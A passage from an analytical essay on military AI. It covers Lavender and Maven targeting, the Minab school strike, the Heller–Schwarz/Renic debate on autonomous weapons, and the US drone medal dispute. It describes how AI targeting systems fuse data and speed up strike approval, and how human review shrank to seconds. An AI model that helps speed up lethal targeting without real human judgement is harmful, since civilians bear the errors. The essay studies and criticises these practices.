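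The error rate is harder to trust because no outsider has examined the sample it comes from. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

### One target every 48 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with the help of Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, describes how Maven combines satellite imagery, intercepted signals and public sources such as social media. If an Iranian writes on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed the house, Maven can match the message with satellite detections of military radio signals. It can then generate a target, recommend a weapon and assess the damage afterwards.

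According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, the campaign struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours, which works out at about one every 48 seconds. The figure may be too high. India TV (2026), relaying The Washington Post, reports about 900 missiles in the first twelve hours and nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24. Several missiles can hit one target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives more than 1,000 targets for the first day and calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000.

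The pace was very high by any of these counts. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, provides two recent campaigns for comparison:

| Campaign | Reported targets | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | 1,000 in 52 days | 75 minutes |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 19 minutes |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026, first month | 13,000 in about 30 days | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
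| The same campaign, first 24 hours | 1,000 in one day | 86 seconds |
| The same campaign, first 12 hours | 900 in half a day | 48 seconds |

Someone may have spent much longer than 48 seconds deciding on each target, because many teams work at once. If 30 teams each spend 24 minutes on a target, together they finish one every 48 seconds. Much of the work also happens before a war begins. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, so an analyst could have spent days studying a naval base months before a missile hit it. The 20 seconds reported for Lavender, by contrast, was B.'s account of how long the review itself took.

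Earlier planning explains less as a campaign goes on. An air force that has attacked 13,000 targets in a month has probably used up many of those it prepared in peacetime, and has to find new ones during the war. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the American forces in the region, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI could complete in seconds processes that had taken hours or days. His assurance leaves open how long people spent on those decisions and what information they had.

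Speed also harms a military campaign if leaders mistake it for success. De Roucy-Rochegonde counts fourteen of the Iranian regime's fifteen most senior figures among the dead, yet nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. He thought the targeting software was working roughly as intended, but that nobody had designed it to assess whether more strikes would win the war.

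### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 people killed, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts are higher. KEYT, an American television station, cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The sources broadly agree that more than 150 people died and that most were children.

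The basic cause is also fairly well established. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings described by The New York Times (2026). The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International and cited by Air Force Times show a wall appearing between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016, and the school had its own website. The record had thus been wrong for about a decade, and a faster or slower decision on the day would have made no difference unless somebody had checked it.

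People had several chances to do so. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence. The platform the Pentagon used to develop targets had displayed those warnings. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

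AI's role is much less clear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and no public evidence shows that it did. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Moffett cites officials who blamed outdated data rather than a fault in the technology.

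In September 2026 Bloomberg reported a more complicated explanation, based on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the review attributed the strike to old intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since AI was only one of the causes listed and relying on it too much is a human failing. The Pentagon had not released the review, so outsiders could not see what the overreliance involved.

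Automation bias only partly explains the case. Staff may have assumed that a modern system would catch an obsolete entry. But if CNN's sources are right, the software warned that the intelligence was old, and people chose not to act on the warning. More automation might have helped. The Decoder mentions a proposal to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

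Checking by hand would not have taken many analysts either. If an analyst needed ten minutes to look at a recent image and search for the building online, 21 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. But Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically reduced an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

Critics of the strike base their legal case on this failure to verify. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows that the United States did not take all feasible precautions. According to Moffett, a UN fact-finding mission concluded for a similar reason that the attack was probably a war crime. Neither argument depends on whether AI was involved.

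### Systematic killing and dehumanisation

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz published *Crimes of Dispassion* in December 2023, a few months before the Lavender investigation. They agree with advocates of autonomous weapons that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and fear. But they argue that people have also killed on a vast scale in a cold and orderly way, and that autonomous weapons would make this kind of killing easier.

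Renic and Schwarz argue that a system that kills many people has to sort them into categories, and that these categories hide differences that might show a particular person should not die. With AI, a person may be classed as an "enemy" because of a statistical pattern that has little to do with what he has done or intends, and he cannot know about it or contest it. They say that this devalues the people targeted and also damages the moral agency of those who do the killing.

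To explain the second effect, they use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence:

- **Authorisation:** someone in authority orders or approves the killing, so the subordinate no longer feels that the decision is his own.
- **Routinisation:** the killing becomes a series of small tasks, which leave few occasions for moral doubt.
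- **Dehumanisation:** the killers stop regarding the victims as people to whom moral rules apply.

Renic and Schwarz's historical examples range from colonial wars to Nazi camps, although they expressly deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. The closest parallel to Lavender is the Vietnam War, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to manage by numbers, chiefly the body count. This gave soldiers a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could, and anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes might count as a suspect. Wayne Smith, a US medic, later said the system had created an incentive for death. A more recent example is the American drone programme, where analysts called a hunted person a "selector" instead of using his name, according to an intelligence source.

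Abraham's interviews fit Kelman's scheme closely, even though Lavender left people in the loop. The army gave general approval to use the lists, and officers said they had to treat a name on them almost as an order. The twenty-second checks made approval routine. One officer called junior suspects "garbage targets", and another said that if a strike failed he moved on at once, because 36,000 more were waiting. B. defended cold killing, saying that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

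B.'s remark can support either side. An advocate of autonomy could say that software kept a grieving officer's anger out of the choice of targets. Renic and Schwarz would answer that it also removed the reluctance he might have felt. The interviews do not show which effect was larger, because they include no comparison with officers who chose targets by hand in the same war. Israeli society was grieving and angry after 7 October, so officers might have spoken of Palestinians in the same way without Lavender.

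The history of drones is a further reason for caution. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that dehumanisation in drone warfare occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts describe crews as feeling close to the people they watched and suffering for it. A crew may follow one man for days and see him with his children, while an officer who hears a voice for a few seconds learns almost nothing about the person. The amount of attention may therefore matter more than the distance or the machine.

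Slow procedures may have a moral use. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites the scholar John Emery, who calls such delays "meaningful inefficiencies" because they leave room for ethical thought. The old Israeli procedure for approving a target was inefficient in this sense because it forced an officer to find out who the man was and where he lived, which might have given the officer a reason to stop. Schwarz goes further in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), arguing that responsibility means answering to the people affected as humans rather than as datapoints, and that an army can comply with the law without doing this.

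### The moral buffer

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, had described a related danger two decades earlier. She used the term "moral buffer" for the way a computer interface can distance users from the consequences of their actions. The user of a weapon may come to feel that the computer made the decision, and so feel less responsible for the result.

This buffer differs from automation bias, which is a mistake about whether the machine is right. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong may still approve the strike because it does not feel like his own choice. Better training in the software's error rates could correct the bias without removing the buffer. The officers whom Abraham interviewed knew the reported error rate, so the buffer explains their conduct better than overconfidence does.

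One of them said he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him then, and seemed "a serious decision" only in retrospect. A moral buffer could have this effect, but so could haste, exhaustion or a wish to please superiors. Interface designers might reduce the buffer by showing who lives in a house or by making the officer write down a reason for each attack, though these steps could also become routine for officers who approve dozens of targets a day.

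### Policy or software?

Defenders of these systems have a strong reply: people have killed in huge numbers without them. Renic and Schwarz's own examples support this. They cite estimates of 1.1 million to 3.8 million violent deaths in Vietnam, where soldiers without AI applied a crude idea of the enemy. They accept that systematic killing is older than autonomous weapons and claim only that such weapons accelerate its worst features.

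The reply is stronger still for Gaza, because people set every important threshold there. Commanders decided that junior members were worth killing at home, and they set the minimum rating for a target and the number of civilians who could die. According to B., in the first week, before the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists, it attacked almost without considering civilian deaths. It then reduced the limit for each junior suspect from 15 civilians to five, which made attacks much harder because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Later it raised the limit again. These changes affected how many people could die, and none required changing the software.

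Lawfare similarly blames Minab on a deeply flawed targeting process rather than the presence of AI. It argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce harm to civilians, if its leaders commit to doing so.

But software can affect which policies are practical. A former Israeli chief of staff said that one AI system could produce about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year, according to Tech Brew. Under the old procedure, an order to kill every junior member of Hamas at home would have run into trouble within days, because the army did not know who most of them were and lacked the staff to find out. Abraham argues that the army could not have marked tens of thousands of people without AI. Commanders were responsible for the policy, but Lavender removed a practical limit on it, although nobody had intended that limit as a safeguard.

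## Are human soldiers more humane? The dispute between Heller and his critics

By their own account, the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets spent a few seconds on each one, so human approval did little to protect the families in the houses. Many objections to autonomous weapons nevertheless assume that it is better for a human to decide to kill than for a machine. Heller, a professor of international law who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, disputed this assumption in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, published in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2023. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and fear, and does what he means to do. Heller says that no such soldier exists, and he expects machines eventually to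 obey humanitarian law better than real soldiers do.

The journal published two replies in May 2025. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who also wrote *Crimes of Dispassion*, denied that their case depends on good soldiers. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) objected that people and machines increasingly choose targets together, so it makes little sense to ask which is better. Heller then answered both in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

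### Four claims about killing

Some objections to autonomous weapons would hold even if the weapons did less harm than soldiers. Philosophers call these objections deontological because they rest on duty rather than results. Heller finds four such claims in the literature: only humans have morality, only humans suffer, only humans risk their lives, and only humans can kill with dignity.

The moral claim is that taking a life is too grave a decision for anything that cannot understand it. Christof Heyns, the former UN investigator, wrote that a machine is "bloodless and without morality or mortality", and that a human being should decide afresh each time. Heller replies that the people who wrote the weapon's firing rule and launched it decided to kill, and that the weapon only applies the rule. Such a rule might be to fire when a camera image matches a stored image with a probability above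 95%.

The Red Cross makes the subtler objection that the user of an autonomous weapon does not intend each specific attack. Heller answers that the same has long been true of other weapons, such as the Mark 46 torpedo, which seeks out any submarine within its range. Infantry also shoot at places where they only suspect an enemy, to make him move or fire back.

Schwarz and Renic do not think these weapons are comparable. The systems that worry them would identify targets by a much broader set of characteristics, and with much more autonomy, than a torpedo does. They add that a soldier who fires at a suspected position may not know whom he will hit, but he understands what it means to kill someone. The difference between a torpedo in the open sea and a drone over a town depends largely on how broadly people describe the target and where they send the weapon. It therefore supports strict limits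 on target descriptions and areas of use better than a ban on every weapon that selects its own target.

The claim about suffering is that killing should weigh on the killer's conscience. Heller says that soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive and have no time to reflect. Those who kill from a distance may feel little even afterwards, and he quotes a drone pilot who called it "like a video game". He cites several studies in which drone operators had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat. One study also found fewer psychiatric symptoms in the pilots of crewed aircraft than in drone operators, so distance cannot be the whole explanation. A soldier's later suffering does not help the person he killed. It helps only if the prospect of it makes soldiers hold back, which these studies did not measure.

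Heller argues that if the claim about risk were true, most modern killing would be wrong, including high-altitude bombing and sniping. Schwarz and Renic reply that few if any critics believe a soldier may kill only when he risks his own life.

Heller objects to all four claims because they would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons saved civilians. He admits that he cannot refute someone who accepts this consequence. But he points out that even Robert Sparrow, who supports a ban, concedes there would be a strong case for a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human troops do.

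### Tired, frightened and angry soldiers

Heller begins the evidence about soldiers with a scene that Human Rights Watch imagined in 2012. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting for them to stop. Human Rights Watch thought a soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only a running person and two armed people.

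Heller grants that a human would understand this scene better if the guns looked real and the mother did not shout a word such as "toy". He then makes the scene more realistic by supposing that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has recently watched a friend die. It is hot and noisy, there is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. The recruit still has the human ability to read the mother's face, but Heller thinks he is very likely to make a fatal mistake.

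He supports this with decades of psychological research, including these findings:

| Who took part | Condition | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian military cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants |
| Soldiers | 49 minutes of demanding mental work | 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake |
| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40% |
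| Police officers | High anxiety | Wrong decisions about whether to shoot almost doubled, to nearly 20% |
| American soldiers | Anger | More likely to kick, hit or verbally abuse non-combatants |

Expectations also distort what soldiers see. After looking at pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing, American cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun. In another experiment, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. Operators of the Patriot system judged the same aircraft differently depending on the order in which information arrived, and misleading clues distorted their judgment most when they came early.

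Heller doubts that training can solve the problem. The US Army has studied ways to make soldiers think more slowly and consider alternatives, but found that combat often leaves no time for this. In a naval air defence simulation, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

These studies are good evidence that stress and exhaustion make people worse at deciding whom to shoot, but much weaker evidence that a machine would do better, because they did not test a machine on the same task. They also could not detect mercy, because a test of whether to shoot usually has a correct answer, and someone who recognised an armed enemy and chose to spare him would be marked wrong.

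Heller's evidence about machines is weaker. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and a weapon detector that recognised certain guns with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic traced the second figure to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. In his rejoinder, Heller agrees that readers should be very sceptical of such corporate claims.

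Schwarz and Renic's own prediction that AI would be useful mainly for narrow, clearly defined tasks is doubtful. The general-purpose models of 2026 can do far more, although a system may still perform worse in battle than in tests.

### Is the comparison the right test?

Schwarz and Renic call comparing humans with machines unproductive. They accept that soldiers are flawed, and say they know of no critic whose argument depends on soldiers being mostly good. In their view, the law of war was always meant for fallible humans, and it presupposes someone who can understand a killing, judge it and take responsibility for it. They argue that a machine cannot do this however accurately it shoots, so comparing accuracy leaves out what matters most to them.

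Schwarz and Renic also argue that the machine would do worse than soldiers in a fair comparison. Heller compares tired soldiers with a machine that might exist one day, whereas they want to compare soldiers with autonomous violence "as it actually manifests". Their example is the American Maven system, which still has a person in the loop. Its users could approve as many as 80 targets an hour by repeatedly clicking "Accept". Schwarz and Renic conclude that armies value these systems for speed and volume, and would not necessarily use a more accurate machine more humanely.

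Bo doubts the comparison for different reasons. People choose and label the data a machine learns from and decide which behaviour counts as suspicious. The machine in turn influences what an officer sees and chooses. When a strike kills the wrong person, it may be impossible to separate the human error from the machine's. There are also no good statistics on how often human soldiers choose the wrong target. States have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful, and Bo asks whether it would be 50% or 70%.

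Heller replies that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it shows that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers, a standard that does not require perfection. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city. As evidence of human performance, he cites psychological experiments and data on marksmanship. In an Army study of 2,000 soldiers, a quarter could not hit six targets in ten. Poor marksmanship endangers civilians because a soldier who correctly identifies a fighter may still hit someone nearby.

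Heller then accuses Schwarz and Renic of wavering, because they dismiss the comparison between human soldiers and machines and, a page later, say it must be made with real machines. He argues that if they reject the comparison, they have to oppose autonomous weapons even where the weapons would save civilians, and that if they accept it, they should change their minds once a machine does better than human soldiers.

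The accusation is only partly fair. Schwarz and Renic introduce their practical argument with the words "even if", so they are arguing that the comparison is wrong in principle and that the machine would lose it anyway. They can hold both views without contradiction. But they do not answer Heller's question of how many additional civilian deaths they would accept to keep the decision in human hands.

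Heller is less convincing when he complains that his own position could be proved wrong and his critics' could not. His prediction that machines will outperform soldiers can be tested. But he also believes that the suffering and deaths a weapon causes should determine whether an army may use it, and no experiment could refute that moral principle either.

Bo's objection is easier to meet. An army could run the same exercise with two platoons, one with an autonomous weapon and one without, and count the wrongful attacks by each. It would not need to know whether the human or the machine caused a particular error. But the test would still use soldiers' present conduct as the standard, which Bo does not think is good enough. Heller says that a lack of accountability for autonomous weapons matters only if it is worse than the existing lack for soldiers, who often go unpunished for honest mistakes.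 Bo replies that armies too readily describe failures of the whole targeting process as mistakes, and that nobody should treat this as inevitable.

### How much judgement the law requires

Part of the dispute is about what a soldier has to understand to obey the law. Heller argues that most rules depend on things anyone can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight, and he is surrendering once he raises his hands or waves a white flag, whatever he intends. Heller says that such rules have a "machine logic", which is also why frightened humans can follow them.

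Bo answers that the law requires judgement in context as well as recognition, and that many states admit it is hard to train a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. Heller's account works best for a soldier who gives a standard signal, which a badly wounded soldier may be unable to give.

Heller concedes more about proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. A commander may have to weigh destroying a power station that civilians rely on against destroying one tank and its crew, with no common unit for comparing them. Heller expects machines to struggle with this, but doubts that humans do it well. Critics can reply that a commander who judges badly can at least explain what he was trying to achieve, and that others can then dispute his reasons.

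### What an attacker owes the person he kills

The argument from dignity begins with the idea that even a lawful target's life has value, and that an attacker owes him some recognition of this. Heyns wrote that letting a machine decide whether to use force against someone may amount to treating him as an object. One version of the argument concerns the attacker's state of mind, and another the victim's experience.

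Older weapons do not obviously give the victim any more recognition than autonomous ones. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet know nothing about the people below them. Britain's Brimstone missile can seek out a tank by its radar signature, without anyone considering the crew inside. Someone under bombardment usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine fired the shell. Heller adds that some people might prefer the machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a victim may feel more anguish if the person killing him could take pity on him and does not.

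Critics could accept the comparison and condemn these weapons as well. Most states have banned anti-personnel landmines, though mainly for the injuries they cause. But if the absence of recognition is enough to make a weapon wrong, the argument also rules out much of modern artillery and bombing, which most campaigners do not propose. They therefore need to identify something that a bomber crew's attack has and an autonomous weapon's attack lacks.

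Schwarz and Renic point to the crew's understanding of what they are doing. Heller asks how this understanding restrains violence. If it never changes what the crew do, the people on the ground gain nothing they could notice.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky recognise this difficulty. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can obey the law at least as well as humans. They then ask what the moral difference is between a programmer and a soldier who apply the same rules to the same lawful target, and answer that the soldier can still decide not to shoot.

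### The soldier at Anzio

During the Second World War, British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, saw a German soldier who was enjoying the spring weather so much that he had not noticed he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. The political philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with several others in which soldiers spared an enemy who looked vulnerable or ridiculous.

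The British soldiers were legally free to kill him, because he had not surrendered and was neither wounded nor a prisoner. In 2009 the Red Cross argued that general principles create a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but important states and legal commentators largely rejected the argument.

Heller is not convinced that the soldiers did the right thing. Their sergeant thought they should have shot the man, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. The soldiers also could not know whether he would later murder prisoners or civilians. Heller argues that mercy is harmless to an army only while it is rare. If enough soldiers spared the enemy, their side would lose, and it might be the side defending itself against aggression. He thinks mercy is rare, citing figures from Vietnam that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat.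 Compassion also doesn't protect people whom soldiers kill by mistake, and he cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Shany and Shereshevsky draw the opposite lesson from Walzer's stories. They quote another of them, in which the writer George Orwell did not shoot at an enemy in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell wrote that such a man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Pity may have moved Orwell, but Shany and Shereshevsky say it hardly matters whether a soldier holds his fire out of compassion, principle or a passing whim. They care that he can step out of his role, and that the man in his sights can hope he will. They see this freedom as part of both men's human dignity.

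This argument does not depend on soldiers having good feelings, so the usual reply that soldiers also feel anger and hatred does not rebut it. But a soldier who is free to depart from his role can also do so by committing a crime. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that anger or cruelty might lead soldiers to break the law, but their argument concerns the freedom to spare lawful targets. Heller's evidence suggests that real soldiers would also shoot people who are not lawful targets.

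Schwarz and Renic do not discuss Anzio in their reply, but they say that machines are not sensitive to vulnerability, and that sensitivity seems to be what stopped the British soldiers. Bo does not discuss Anzio either, but her argument about teams suggests that the result could depend on what the soldiers are shown. The British soldiers would have had nothing to debate if they had seen only a symbol marked "enemy" on a screen.

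### How a more lawful weapon could kill more people

Shany and Shereshevsky also argue that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one. Armies have always used this permission selectively. A machine that attacked every target the law allowed would not break any rule, but it would turn the legal maximum into ordinary practice.

Suppose that a platoon has 100 encounters, 80 with enemy soldiers who are lawful targets and 20 with civilians, and that everyone who is shot dies.

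| | Enemy soldiers killed | Civilians killed by mistake | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
| Autonomous weapon | 80 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 81 |

The machine makes a quarter as many mistakes and kills five more people. It does better on Heller's test, which counts compliance with the law. Someone who thinks the deaths of enemy soldiers also matter might favour the humans. The sergeant's objection applies here too, because if the eight soldiers whom the humans spared went on to kill more than five people between them, the humans' advantage would disappear. Mercy would not explain all eight survivals either, since some soldiers fail to shoot because they are frightened or slow.

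A programmer could build some mercy into the software, for example with a rule against firing at a soldier who is unarmed and unaware of the weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a weapon would weaken their legal argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They are less sure that it would weaken their argument from choice, because the mercy would still follow a script. That difference would presumably not have mattered to the German soldier at Anzio, who would have lived either way. As with surrender, though, enemies could exploit a fixed rule once they learned it.

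The argument from choice has another limit: some existing weapons also give soldiers no chance to change their minds after firing. A cruise missile may fly for 15 minutes after launch, and nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile. An autonomous weapon ends the choice earlier, before anyone knows who the target will be, and may go on attacking for hours. This difference is serious, but it is one of degree. Shany and Shereshevsky also do not treat their principle as absolute. They accept that a dramatic reduction in harm and suffering might override it, but do not say how large the reduction would have to be.

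### Which claims survive

Heller is right that people idealise soldiers when they present human compassion as a safeguard for civilians without counting the civilians whom soldiers kill in anger, fear or error. But this criticism does not apply to Schwarz and Renic, who expect little of soldiers, or to Shany and Shereshevsky, who accept that machines may comply with the law better than soldiers do.

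The claim that only humans suffer is the weakest of the claims about killing, unless someone can show that the prospect of guilt restrains soldiers. Only humans have morality, but this does not by itself make it wrong for people to write rules for a machine to carry out, and they remain responsible for the rules they write. The claim about dignity survives in a narrower form. A bomber crew may give the person targeted no more recognition than a machine would, but a human who decides at the moment of attack can still spare him.

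Armies still need to compare humans and machines, because without the comparison they could choose the option that kills more civilians. But Heller's version of the test counts only violations of the law, so it leaves out the restraint of a soldier who could lawfully shoot but doesn't. Heller's main concern is soldiers' unlawful shots, while Shany and Shereshevsky's is that machines would never withhold a lawful one. A weapon could in principle address both concerns by blocking shots it identified as unlawful and leaving a person to decide on the rest. That person would need enough time and a clear enough view of the target to have a reason to hold fire.

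## Courage without risk: the American medal for drone crews and the warrior ethos

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on a soldier who can decide not to shoot. The warrior-ethos objection concerns what happens to the military profession when its members can kill without danger or leave the killing to a machine. Americans argued over part of this question in 2013, after the Pentagon created a medal for service members who had affected a battle from a safe distance.

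### The Distinguished Warfare Medal

Leon Panetta, the outgoing defence secretary, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal on 13 February 2013. It was for a single extraordinary act that directly affected a military operation, and the recipient did not have to be near the fighting. Garamone (2013), in *New Medal Recognizes Changing Face of Conflict, Official Says*, lists a Pentagon official's examples of possible recipients: an operator whose drone destroys a specific target, a participant in a cyber attack, or someone who directs troops in a battle from elsewhere.

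The protest was mostly about the medal's rank. The Pentagon placed it just below the Distinguished Flying Cross and just above the Bronze Star in the American order of precedence, so it also outranked the Purple Heart, which goes to those wounded or killed in action. Opponents derided it as the "Nintendo Medal", according to *Pentagon Debuts 'R' Award Device for Drone Warfare to Mixed Reviews* (2016). The Veterans of Foreign Wars, which had two million members including its auxiliaries, argued that medals people can earn only in direct combat must mean more than medals for service in the rear.

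Congress took up the complaint within two weeks, when three House members with military backgrounds introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from ranking the medal equal to or above the Purple Heart. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Seek to Change New Medal’s Precedence* reported more than 40 co-sponsors by 7 March, and the bill later had 124. In the Senate, Manchin (2013), in *Military Medal Precedence*, supported the medal but opposed its rank, and 21 other senators signed his letter. The Pentagon had pointed out that other medals for non-combat service, such as the Legion of Merit, already outranked the Bronze Star. Manchin replied that those medals recognise long service, whereas this one would place a single act in "relative safety" above a single act under fire.

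The Pentagon had a fair answer to part of this criticism. The highest awards for valour, from the Silver Star up to the Medal of Honor, would still rank above the new medal. Only 2.4% of Bronze Stars carried the "V" that marks an award for valour. But the critics had a point about those, because a soldier's Bronze Star for heroism under fire would still have ranked below the medal given to a drone operator in Nevada.

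The Bronze Star came out of a similar grievance. Manchin told the Senate that an American colonel proposed it in 1943 as the "Ground Medal", because flight crews were receiving an Air Medal and the infantry had no equivalent. General George Marshall warned President Roosevelt that the Air Medal was hurting the morale of riflemen, who were suffering the heaviest losses. The infantry were complaining about airmen who also risked their lives, so soldiers were comparing degrees of danger and hardship long before anyone could fight without danger.

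On 19 February the Pentagon's press secretary said that the medal would keep its rank, partly because the services would award it rarely (Garamone, *New medal to retain place in order of precedence*). Chuck Hagel, a combat veteran of Vietnam, became defence secretary on 27 February. He initially told the VFW that he was satisfied with the rank, but then asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to lead a review. Hagel cancelled the medal on 15 April, 61 days after the announcement (Garamone, 2013, *Hagel eliminates 'Distinguished Warfare Medal'*), before anyone had received it.

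### What replaced the medal

Hagel promised a small device that service members could attach to existing medals. In January 2016 the Pentagon introduced a bronze "R", for "remote", along with a "C" for combat conditions, and reserved the older "V" for valour. The U.S. Air Force's *AF releases criteria for new valor “V”, combat “C” and remote “R” devices* explains the differences. In 2019 the Air Force added a campaign medal for remote crews, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal* gives the conditions for receiving it.

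| Award | What it recognises | Danger from the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished Warfare Medal (2013, cancelled) | One extraordinary act with a direct effect on an operation | Irrelevant |
| "V" device | Heroism in combat | Part of what it honours |
| "C" device | Good performance under combat conditions | Required |
| "R" device (2016) | Direct use of a weapon system with an immediate effect on an operation | Must be absent |
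| Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal (2019) | Direct participation in a named operation from a distance | Must be absent |

The awards that replaced the 2013 medal, which could be given regardless of danger, are only for people who were not exposed to it. Remote crews now have their own recognition, but it cannot compete with recognition for risk. The campaign medal also carries no points towards promotion. General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, nevertheless said that the crews "play a crucial role in every campaign we undertake", according to *Here Are the Criteria for the Air Force's New Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal* (2019).

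The dispute suggests that the American military will honour effect as well as risk, provided that effect does not rank above risk. It already honoured skill, since drone operators had received decorations for airmanship. Responsibility is harder to find in the criteria. A crew that watched a house for six hours, noticed a child at the door and refused to fire would have struggled to qualify for the "R", because the device rewards using a weapon. Yet military ethicists want this kind of conduct most from drone crews. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019) argues that a crew needs justice and practical wisdom to decide when to use force, whether or not it needs physical courage.

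The veterans objected to the medal's rank among other decorations, so their objection does not show that remote killing is wrong or that the crews lack virtue. Writers on the warrior ethos make those stronger claims, using three separate arguments. The first is that soldiers may kill only because they risk being killed. The second is that courage and the other martial virtues have no place where there is no danger. The third, about moral deskilling, is that soldiers lose these virtues without practice.

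### Does the right to kill depend on risk?

De Roucy-Rochegonde traces the soldier's "licence to kill" to the fact that everyone in combat faces death. She quotes Albert Camus's idea that one life is given in exchange for another, so only someone prepared to die may kill. Camus was writing about Russian revolutionaries who expected to hang for their assassinations, and applying his idea to armies requires a further argument. De Roucy-Rochegonde also cites Hegel's view that a fighter understands what a weapon is only by being its target as well as its user. She takes the phrase "crisis of the military ethos" from the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who wrote *Théorie du drone* (2013), and asks what values the profession will rest on if soldiers can no longer sacrifice their lives.

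Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, set out a version of the argument that rests on self-defence. A soldier may kill an enemy because the enemy threatens him. If the enemy cannot reach him, there is no threat, and the soldier may no longer kill him. Every army tries to put its own soldiers out of danger, but by this reasoning an army that fully succeeded would lose its right to go on fighting. The legal scholar Paul Kahn called this "the paradox of riskless warfare" in 2002.

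Older weapons raise the question of when the risk has to exist. A sniper's victim usually does not know that anyone is aiming at him, and a submarine can sink a cargo ship that cannot shoot back. If the right to kill depends on mutual risk at the moment of attack, both killings are wrong, and Heller points out that most modern killing would be wrong too. The law also lets soldiers fire on fleeing enemies because they may regroup and attack again.

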